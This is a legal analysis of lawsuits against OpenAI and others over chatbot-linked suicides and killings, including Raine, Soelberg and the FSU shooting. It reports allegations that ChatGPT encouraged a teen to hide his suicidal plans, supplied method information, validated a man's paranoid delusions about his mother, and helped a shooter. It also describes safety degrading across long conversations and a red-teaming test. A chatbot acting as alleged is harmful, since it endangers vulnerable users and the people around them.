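Bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and people with unproven injury claims generally get paid after secured lenders. Because Character Technologies' debts far exceed the opening bid, a family whose suit is still open may recover little from the company unless insurance covers the claim. The pause does not usually protect other defendants, so Google is the more valuable defendant to sue. Conway allowed two main claims against Google to proceed. The claim that Google supplied a defective component requires no proof of knowledge, but the aiding and abetting claim depends on what Google actually knew, so its employees' research could matter most to that claim.

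## Raine v. OpenAI: published safety documents as evidence of a defect

Megan Garcia relied on research about an earlier chatbot from a different company. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's death, quote OpenAI's own publications about the product he used.

Adam Raine lived in California and started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. That autumn he began telling it about his loneliness and anxiety, and then about thoughts of suicide. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a farewell note.

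Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. That October, their law firm, Edelson PC, filed an expanded complaint, the *First Amended Complaint*. Four of its seven claims are product claims, which allege defective design and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

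The product claims draw on six OpenAI documents, and their dates matter a great deal.

| Document | Date | Time from Adam's death | What the Raines offer it to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines for ChatGPT | July 2022 | 33 months before | A strict rule on self-harm was workable |
| Model Spec, first version | May 8, 2024 | 11 months before | OpenAI chose to drop that rule |
| Model Spec, revised | February 12, 2025 | 2 months before | OpenAI loosened its rules again, knowing the danger |
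| Statement on GPT-4o's agreeableness | Late April 2025 | More than 2 weeks after | Flattery was a design error |
| GPT-5 system card | August 7, 2025 | 4 months after | Earlier tests missed failures in long conversations |
| "Helping people when they need it most" | August 26, 2025 | 4½ months after | OpenAI knew its safeguards could weaken |

The documents from before his death are mostly rules for the model. OpenAI made its clearest admissions that something had gone wrong only afterwards.

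### The rules on self-harm

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's published statement of how it wants its models to behave. It replaced the 2022 guidelines, which listed self-harm among several kinds of content that ChatGPT should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that".

The Raines describe the old rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the guidelines they quote defined the category more narrowly, as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for such content. The quoted passage addresses someone who should "still take on a task" and refers to the Assistant in the third person, so OpenAI seems to have written it for people preparing training examples.

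The old rule is the main safer design that the Raines propose. Read narrowly, it would have covered Adam's questions about suicide methods, but perhaps not the months of conversation about despair that, according to his parents, made him dependent on the chatbot.

OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Model Spec instructed the model to respond to mental health topics by giving users "a space" to feel heard, encouraging them to seek support and providing crisis resources, and said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines argue that OpenAI introduced this last rule to keep people talking. They also say the new rules contradicted each other, since the model had to refuse requests about self-harm but also "assume best intentions", and could not ask users what they meant.

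That second argument is hard to reconcile with the first. If the Spec still required the model to refuse self-harm requests, OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT should treat a person in distress but kept its ban on helping that person self-harm. A jury could find that change reckless, but it is smaller than the wholesale removal that Edelson PC alleges elsewhere.

In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the section on "disallowed content" to one headed "Take extra care in risky situations", which required the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The Raines acknowledge that the same version prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but they call that rule ineffective.

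The February revision also contains the most useful sentence for proving what OpenAI knew. OpenAI wrote that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and gave self-harm instructions as an example. It therefore publicly acknowledged this particular danger two months before Adam died. OpenAI can fairly answer a charge of indifference by saying that it described the danger in order to tell the model to avoid it, but it would then be conceding that the harm was foreseeable.

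OpenAI can also argue that its published rules did not cause the harm, because ChatGPT broke the Spec if it encouraged a suicidal boy. Altman has said that the company publishes the Spec so that people can see what behaviour it is aiming for. The Raines reply that the rules did cause the harm. They match Adam's conversations to a pattern they find in the February version, in which the model acknowledges the user's feelings, offers reassurance and then keeps the conversation going.

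Blaming a departure from the Spec carries its own risk for OpenAI. A product that departs from its intended design has a manufacturing defect, however careful its maker was. Courts normally use that category for one bad unit among many good ones, and the Raines have not pleaded it. Even so, a product's failure to behave as its maker intended has never been a strong defence in product liability.

The Raines say that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT in February 2025, but publishing a new rule does not retrain a model. They would need internal records to show which rules OpenAI had used to train the versions that Adam talked to. They point out that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, but either a change in the model or a worsening crisis could explain that increase.

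### The statement about agreeableness

The Raines allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to flatter users, even users in danger. As evidence, they quote OpenAI's concession that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, OpenAI wrote, the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

This is an unusually direct admission of a design error, because OpenAI identified both the bad behaviour and the mistake that produced it. However, OpenAI was writing about a GPT-4o update that it released on April 25, 2025, two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew within days. Edelson PC quote the passage without a date, as though it described GPT-4o generally.

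The statement may still be relevant. If earlier versions came from the same kind of training, they may have had a milder form of the same fault, and Adam's chat logs might show it. The Raines would have to prove that the earlier versions shared the fault, though, because OpenAI conceded it only in a version that Adam never used.

### The system card and the two test scores

The GPT-5 system card includes figures for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. According to the Raines, OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question at a time and recording the answer. GPT-4o passed 100 percent of these tests in the category "self-harm/instructions", but only 73.5 percent when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several rounds of messages.

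The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations. If they are right, this supports the negligence claims well, because OpenAI would have done little testing of the model in the kind of use it was designed for.

Some of the drop between the two tests may come from harder questions rather than longer conversations, unless both tests used similar requests. Because testers selected the conversations, the failure rate also does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure. OpenAI still measured a large weakness in the model and for the kind of harm at issue in Raine.

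The scores also help the Raines show that the risk was knowable, as their strict liability claim for failure to warn requires. OpenAI found this weakness in a model that was more than a year old by continuing the conversation past the first answer. As the Raines describe it, that method required no new scientific advance, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could call the risk unknowable in May 2024.

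The system card may make it harder to prove that OpenAI actually knew of the danger. If OpenAI had not run the longer tests before launch, it had no bad results to hide, yet the Raines also allege that it "actively concealed" the danger. They can plead both theories before they have seen the internal files, but a jury will eventually want to know which one is true. Ignorance through poor testing supports a claim of negligence but not punitive damages, which require conscious disregard.

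### The blog post and what OpenAI knew before April 2025

OpenAI published "Helping people when they need it most" on the day the Raines sued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

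The Raines slightly overstate what OpenAI admitted. They say OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "degrade" in conversations of more than one turn, but they omit its qualifiers "sometimes" and "may". They also suggest that OpenAI admitted this only after their lawsuit had exposed its testing methods, but OpenAI had published the test scores 19 days before they sued.

The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI published the post 137 days after Adam's death and could have learned of the problem in between. OpenAI wrote that "we have learned over time", which suggests that the learning started well before the post, but it didn't say when. The Raines don't give a date either. They allege that OpenAI either found the problem in its hurried testing before launch or learned of it "in the ensuing months".

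A judge deciding whether the case may continue can probably accept that inference, since the plaintiffs have had little access to the company's records. At trial, the Raines will want dated evidence, such as test results or incident reports from before April 11, 2025. They can use the post to identify which documents to request, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that documents about a problem it has publicly described are irrelevant.

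The design and warning claims can succeed without proof that OpenAI actually knew of the danger. The missing date matters most for punitive damages, because the company could not have consciously disregarded the danger before learning of it.

The Raines rely more on the launch to support punitive damages. They allege that Altman moved it forward to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Much of this comes from press reports and former employees. If true, it would also satisfy California's requirement that a senior person took part in the misconduct. But it would show only general haste, and the Raines would still have to prove that someone senior understood the risk to users like Adam.

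### Whether the rule on later repairs keeps this evidence out

OpenAI released GPT-5 after Adam's death and introduced parental controls in the weeks after the lawsuit. Because the Raines are in a California state court, section 1151 excludes evidence of such later measures from their negligence claims but, under *Ault*, not from their strict liability design claim. The jury might therefore hear about GPT-5 and be told to consider it only for the design claim, an instruction that would be hard to follow.

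The test scores and the admission about long conversations describe the old model, so they look more like the accident reports that several federal courts have admitted as evidence. OpenAI used the blog post both to describe the weakness and to announce improvements, so a judge could admit the description and exclude the announcements.

The Raines mostly mention the parental controls to criticise them as "cosmetic". Section 1151 has little bearing on that argument, since it protects a company that repairs a product, and the Raines say OpenAI has not done so.

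### Candidates for a safer design

Products usually improve, and a better successor does not by itself make the old model legally defective. Even in California, where juries judge a product's danger in hindsight, jurors given the standard instruction consider whether a safer alternative was feasible at the time of manufacture.

GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and four months after Adam died. To use GPT-5 as evidence of a defect, the Raines would have to show that whatever made it safer, perhaps a particular training method or testing on longer conversations, was already feasible while he was using ChatGPT. OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone at any time, unlike a carmaker that has already sold its cars, so the Raines can argue that the relevant date is April 2025, when Adam died, rather than May 2024, when GPT-4o was released.

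They would also have to show that the improvement would probably have saved him. Their passage on the system card describes how OpenAI tested GPT-5 but does not give its score. Suppose that a safer model would fail in 10 of every 100 long conversations, where GPT-4o failed in 26.5. In a single conversation, the safer model would prevent 62 percent of failures:

(26.5 − 10) ÷ 26.5 = 0.62

That is more likely than not. Adam had a great many conversations, however. Over ten of them, if each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure would be:

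- GPT-4o: 1 − 0.735¹⁰ = 95 percent
- Safer model: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

The safer model would still fail about two-thirds of the users whom GPT-4o would fail at least once. These figures are not estimates of real outcomes, because real conversations with the same person are not independent and one failure does not necessarily lead to a death. But they show why a heavy user needs a much larger improvement or a different kind of safeguard.

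Perhaps for that reason, Edelson PC proposes two designs that don't depend on GPT-5. One is the refusal rule from 2022, which OpenAI can hardly call infeasible because it used the rule for almost two years. The other is to end dangerous conversations automatically, as the Raines say ChatGPT already does when a user asks for copyrighted song lyrics.

Figures from the Raines support the second proposal. They say OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. A system that stepped in only above that level would have had 23 chances to do so. It would still have missed his final photograph, which the same software gave a risk score of zero.

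The developer can reply that ending the conversation may also cause harm. Under *Barker*, the jury may consider the drawbacks of the safer design, and a person in crisis may feel abandoned if the only listener available shuts down the conversation. Refusing to print a song lyric doesn't carry that risk. The Raines cite an open letter from September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts immediately by stating that it is not human and directing the user to real help. This response is firmer than the Model Spec's, but it offers more than a bare "I can't answer that".

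OpenAI has the burden of proof here, so it would need evidence that staying in the conversation was better for users. The Raines would respond with the logs of one user for whom it allegedly was not.

The Raines also invoke the consumer expectations test. They argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to coach a child in self-harm, or its safety features to weaken in normal use. Jurors can judge the first expectation without an expert. The second is closer to the technical questions for which *Soule* requires the risk-benefit test, because most people have no view on how a language model should behave after several hundred messages. Unlike Mallory Harcourt, the Raines have pleaded both tests, so losing on one would not by itself defeat their claim.

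### Whether a warning would have reached the family

OpenAI published the scores showing the drop from 100 to 73.5 percent after Adam died, so neither he nor his parents could have learned of it from a system card beforehand. Publishing them earlier would probably have changed little, because neither a boy using ChatGPT for geometry nor his parents would have a reason to look for a technical document about it.

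The Raines say that OpenAI should have told users and families about the risk of dependency and the limits of its safeguards. They allege that such a warning would have allowed them to prevent or monitor Adam's use, and would have made Adam himself more sceptical of what the chatbot told him. The claim about the parents is easier to believe. By the spring of 2025 Adam regarded the chatbot as his closest confidant, and a court might doubt that he would have acted on a notice on the screen. His parents could have acted on a warning, but a notice inside his account might never have reached them.

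They also argue that ChatGPT's visible safety behaviour made things worse, because recommending a hotline gave the impression that somebody had dealt with the problem of suicidal users, while the conversation carried on. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI needed to warn that ChatGPT might stop behaving safely, in addition to saying that help was available.

### OpenAI's answer on causation

In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that Adam's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. OpenAI has separately raised misuse as a defence.

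The Raines have to prove that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not the only cause, so his history does not defeat the claim by itself. They lose if he would have died anyway, and OpenAI can use evidence of long-standing risk to argue that he would have.

The 100 referrals show that the safeguards often worked, but they also fit the pattern OpenAI described in its own blog post, where ChatGPT gives the right answer early and a dangerous one later. A jury would not be impressed by 100 referrals if the safeguards failed when they were most needed.

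The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a "distraction" from what they regard as the real problem, OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule. They add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If so, some of the worst answers did not come from the weakness that OpenAI admitted, and the blog post would prove that OpenAI knew about a different flaw from the one that caused the harm.

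The plaintiffs can try to combine the two by arguing that the Model Spec's rules led ChatGPT to keep talking with Adam long enough for its safeguards to fail. The chat logs would have to support that sequence. If they do, the rules from before his death and the admission from after it become parts of the same explanation.

### The coordinated cases

Other families and users have since brought similar suits, and most procedural decisions now concern all of them together. California allows a judge to coordinate cases from different counties when they raise common questions. In November 2025, seven plaintiffs asked for their suits to be coordinated with the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes their breakdown of the eight cases, five of which were wrongful death claims for people aged between 16 and 48.

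OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The coordinated proceeding, numbered JCCP 5431, covered 12 cases after four were added later. Murphy paused them all, including that of the Raines, who had sued first, until a judge took over the proceeding. The pause also stopped any further challenges to the complaints.

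Coordination helps plaintiffs because much of the evidence overlaps. In their petition, the seven plaintiffs said that their cases involved the same version of the same product. If a court lets the jury see the system card in one case, that ruling is likely to guide the others. They also stressed that appeals courts have given little guidance on chatbot injuries, a problem that conflicting decisions from several counties would have made worse. Coordination does not settle causation, which depends on each person's history and conversations.

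OpenAI's broadest argument, which would affect every case, is that ChatGPT is a service. The company makes this argument in its court filings, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If a court agreed, plaintiffs would keep their negligence claims but lose the hindsight test, the rule that makes OpenAI justify its design, and the exception that lets them use later repairs as evidence. They would have to prove what OpenAI knew or should have known, so its published documents would matter more.

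The Raines seem to have anticipated a dispute over whether software is a product, since they call ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". They also make the traditional allegation that it was defective when it left the defendants' control, which fits a physical product better than a program running on OpenAI's own servers.

Judge Ethan Schulman oversees the coordinated cases. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant. By December 1 there were 33 suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is not a product in a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. If the court agreed, the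 strict liability claims would end before trial. Otherwise the plaintiffs could pursue those claims, but the ruling would not establish that GPT-4o was defective.

Suits in federal court continue separately. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause a suit over harm to another person. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that whether a defendant failed to warn depends on the specific risks it knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

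The newer coordinated cases also avoid the Raines' difficulty with dates. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. He died in April 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI's post about long conversations, so his family does not need to infer what the company knew from a statement made after his death. They will have to show that the version he used still had the weakness, or another that OpenAI knew of. His father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had thought their son was "totally safe", and that Mathias would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk. OpenAI can argue that its post was a public disclosure, but it would still have to explain how a boy in Lebanon would have found it.

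## Violence suits against OpenAI: which misuse is foreseeable

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' suit on November 25, 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and argued that, to the extent the death had any cause, it was due at least partly to his own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Booth reported in *USA* (2025).

OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which require users to follow its usage policies. Those policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PC Gamer. OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

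The dispute will depend heavily on what Adam typed and what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

Defendants usually plead every defence that might apply, because they can lose any that they leave out of their answer to the complaint. Most of these defences have little effect in a product case. To defeat the claim outright, OpenAI needs to show that the use was unforeseeable.

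### What the terms of use can do

Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person. Adam was 16, and California also lets minors back out of most contracts. The clause about relying on output doesn't fit the Raines' case well, because it concerns people who trust ChatGPT's facts without checking them. The Raines' main complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged their son, not that it misinformed him.

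The terms may still help OpenAI as evidence, since jurors might think that a user who broke a rule shares the blame. But the same rule undermines the argument that nobody could have foreseen the use. The owner of a shallow pool who puts up a "no diving" sign may have given adequate warning, but can't then call diving unforeseeable. OpenAI had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, and its February 2025 Model Spec named the same danger.

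### When misuse defeats a claim and when it reduces damages

Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

Someone who props up a car with a dining chair and crawls underneath probably fits that description, but someone who stands on the chair to change a light bulb does not. If the chair collapses under someone changing a bulb, a jury can find the design defective even though chairs are for sitting on. If the person was also drunk, the jury can hold the manufacturer liable but reduce the damages, because the California Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). A jury that values the injury at $1 million and puts 20 percent of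 the fault on the user would award $800,000.

A distressed teenager who confides in a chatbot he uses for homework is much closer to the person changing the light bulb. In *Raine*, OpenAI can therefore more realistically aim to reduce damages. Even that is awkward, because OpenAI would be asking jurors to blame a suicidal boy for what he told its product, and California jurors compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age.

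The misuse defense works differently when the user hurts somebody else. The victim has not broken any terms of use and is usually not at fault, so the developer has to argue that it could not have foreseen the user's crime, or that the crime was the real cause of the injury.

### The Soelberg suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived with his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. He killed her and then himself on August 5, 2025. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to GPT-4o, which confirmed his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him.

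First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on December 11, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That suit centres on the killing and is now one of the coordinated cases. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, filed a federal suit on December 29 that centres on the suicide.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the federal suit to proceed. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss or pause it under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside for a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. According to Daily Journal, he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law by suggesting that federal courts *must* defer to parallel state cases. He did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective, whether OpenAI had given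 adequate warnings or whether anyone could have foreseen the deaths. As of June 2026, his order was the latest entry in *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, Law360's list of its coverage of the case.

His distinction between knowing of a risk of self-harm and knowing of a risk to others still matters for published acknowledgments of risk. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he made a similar distinction about the design, under which GPT-4o might encourage delusions in a way that leads to violence against others but not to suicide, or the reverse. He was comparing two lawsuits, not ruling on evidence, but if other judges adopt the distinction, a statement about self-harm would prove that OpenAI knew of a danger to its users and might not prove that it knew of one to their relatives.

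That would leave Adams's estate with fewer documents than the Raines have. Much of what the Raines quote is about self-harm. OpenAI's post about long conversations is more general, but it appeared three weeks after the Greenwich deaths.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-4o's agreeableness are more useful to the estate. They came too late to help the Raines' case, but about three months before Soelberg killed his mother. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the update it had just withdrawn had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which is similar to what the estates describe. OpenAI can answer that it had withdrawn that update, and that very few angry users kill anyone.

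### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded at least five. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to PBS. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued OpenAI, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

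Joshi alleges in her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that Ikner uploaded photographs of guns, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how to use them. She also says that he asked when the student union was busiest. She argues that his conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning an attack, but that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to.

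Joshi proposes two safeguards. ChatGPT should not continue conversations that, alone or cumulatively, support harming others. It should also flag high-risk conversations so that a person can review them and consider whether the police need to investigate.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied wrongdoing when Joshi sued, according to Fortune (2026). That September, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, a year and a half after the shooting, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

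OpenAI's argument works better against the second safeguard than the first. Alerting the police to Ikner would have required the company to notice something about him, whereas training a model to stop helping a user who shows it guns and asks about crowds only required OpenAI to expect that some user would do this.

The meaning of "known" is also unclear when a company's software has processed every message but no employee has read them. Under the standard of the bank fraud cases in *Garcia*, red flags that nobody noticed would not be actual knowledge, but for negligence it is enough that the company *should* have known. Joshi's point about what a thinking human would have concluded fits the negligence standard. OpenAI can reply that no human was reviewing the messages and that it had no duty to have someone review them.

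In *McCain*, the duty-of-care precedent in *Garcia*, the Florida Supreme Court said that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the particular injury, but that the defendant need not have foreseen precisely how it happened. OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan is therefore not a complete defense to Joshi's design claim.

### Whether safety publications prove foresight

Joshi alleges that OpenAI had identified ChatGPT's dangers before and during its development, and that the company's Model Spec was "designed to prevent the very harm at issue". She uses OpenAI's safety work as evidence that it expected this kind of attack.

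Other OpenAI publications could support the same argument. The company's usage policies prohibit using its services to harm other people. Its 2023 system card for GPT-4 includes an example from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar. An early version of the model suggested methods, while the released version refused. Since 2024, OpenAI has also published reports on accounts it banned for malicious use, which show that real users have attempted some kinds of misuse.

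With this record, OpenAI could hardly claim that it never expected anyone to ask ChatGPT for help with a killing. But each document covers only certain kinds of misuse, so National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a commentary for practitioners, goes too far when it concludes that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. The reports on banned accounts mostly concern scams, hacking and propaganda, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI foresaw shootings. The question about killing people for a dollar is obviously violent, but a visitor looking for a quiet lunch might ask when a student union is busy. A developer that foresaw the first kind of question did not necessarily foresee that someone would plan an attack using the second.

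### Older cases about products used in crimes

Courts have often refused to hold a manufacturer liable for a crime even when it could have expected crimes of that type. The closest comparison for a documented defect is *Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Co.* (2003). A young woman's tyre failed at night on a remote road in Nebraska, and a man who found her stranded murdered her. Her parents alleged that Ford and Firestone had known for years that these tyres failed. The Nebraska Supreme Court assumed that the companies had been negligent but still ruled for them, because the murder was an intervening cause that they had no duty to anticipate. The court did not think that general knowledge that criminals sometimes attack stranded drivers was enough to create such a duty.

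In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies whose fertiliser products terrorists had allegedly used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The Port Authority argued that the companies could have sold a safer formulation. The court held that they owed no duty to prevent the attack and had not legally caused it. The bombers had used the products as ingredients in a bomb, which was quite different from what the companies sold.

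New York's highest court ruled similarly on handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001). Relatives of shooting victims argued that manufacturers' careless marketing had supplied the illegal gun market. The court held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty, and that the connection between the manufacturers and the criminals was too remote because it ran through distributors, dealers and earlier owners. But it left open a claim against a manufacturer that kept supplying distributors it knew, or had reason to know, were selling guns to traffickers. Courts have had few chances to test such a claim because Congress gave gun makers broad immunity in 2005.

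OpenAI differs from all of these manufacturers because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and it allegedly answered Ikner's questions up to the attack and Soelberg's over several months. A tyre company has no contact with the murderer, and a gun maker has usually lost track of the gun by the time someone fires it.

Courts have been more willing to impose liability when the defendant's own conduct encourages someone to act dangerously. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to listeners who found a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving by young listeners was the risk its broadcasts had created.

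Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) extends this reasoning to crimes. If the likelihood that a third person will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not break the chain of causation, even if it is criminal. A published acknowledgment helps a plaintiff most on this point, because if OpenAI named violence as a reason for a safeguard, it will struggle to argue that violence was an unrelated event when the safeguard failed.

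### Information, encouragement and cause

Even if a crime was foreseeable, plaintiffs must show that the product helped cause it. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence and wrongful death claims.

The suits differ a lot in how easily OpenAI can argue that the violence would have happened without ChatGPT. If a gunman could have found the same facts about his weapons in a manual, and the union's busy hours through an ordinary web search, OpenAI can argue that he would have carried out the attack anyway. That argument is weaker against Adams's estate, which alleges that ChatGPT helped to supply the motive by confirming her son's belief that she was plotting against him, something he could not have found in a manual. But OpenAI can argue that he was already ill and would have reached the same conclusion without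 a chatbot.

A suit from November 2026 alleges both kinds of contribution. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the complaint's allegations that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI could not describe the answers as neutral facts.

### A report about one user

A developer can also receive a warning about a particular user. In a California suit over stalking, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that she sent OpenAI an abuse notice about a ChatGPT user. She says the company called the notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The police later arrested him, and he faced felony charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

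If Doe proves this, OpenAI cannot say it foresaw only a general class of misuse. Her notice is much better evidence than a system card because it identified the person and the danger. It resembles the information in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where a patient told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

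The duty in *Tarasoff* came from the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a court might not find one between a chatbot company and its user. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt that duty even for therapists, which should help OpenAI against the claim that it ought to have warned someone about Ikner. Doe can make a simpler request in any case, because OpenAI could have closed an account on its own service without warning anyone.

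### How much the developer has to do

A company that foresees a crime need only take reasonable precautions against it. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the California Supreme Court weighed the foreseeability of an assault against the burden of preventing it. The court held that a shopping centre need not hire guards unless such violence is highly foreseeable. It thought a plaintiff could rarely show this without evidence of similar crimes on the premises. A report of accounts banned for planning violence might serve as that kind of evidence.

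The burden of human review depends on how many conversations the software flags. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to a petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Suppose that 1 in 10 million of them is planning an attack in a given week, and that the software detects 90 percent of these people but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else:

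- People planning an attack: 700,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 70
- Correct flags: 70 × 0.9 = 63
- False flags: about 700,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 70,000

The software would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every real one. If OpenAI sent every alarm to the police, it would expose many innocent people to investigation and make the 63 useful reports hard to find. If its own staff spent ten minutes on each alarm, they would need about 11,700 hours a week, or roughly 290 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, but Joshi says OpenAI takes in $2 billion a month. These results depend on the invented rates, and a false alarm rate one-tenth as high would cut the staff to about 30.

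Refusing to help is less burdensome than identifying the killer, because the model does not need to work out who is dangerous. It could decline suspicious requests from all 70,063 flagged users, most of whom would lose only an answer. A plaintiff will therefore find it easier to show that OpenAI should have built a more cautious model than to show that it should have identified the killer.

Developers might object that using their test results as proof of foresight punishes those who test most, since publishing the results saves the plaintiff much of the work. According to National Law Review, companies with thorough, documented testing will still be in a materially better position than those without it.

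Both points can be true if courts treat the results as evidence of what the developer foresaw, not as proof that it was careless. A developer that found a weakness, added a good safeguard and tested again can use the same documents to show reasonable care. Those documents help less against a strict liability claim in California, where the maker's care is not the issue.

### Sharing the damages with the criminal

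If the crime does not break the chain of causation, the jury may still have to divide responsibility between the developer and the person who committed it. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California case about an assault in a bar's parking lot, the jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker and 20 percent on the bar. The bar had to pay only 20 percent of the damages for pain and suffering.

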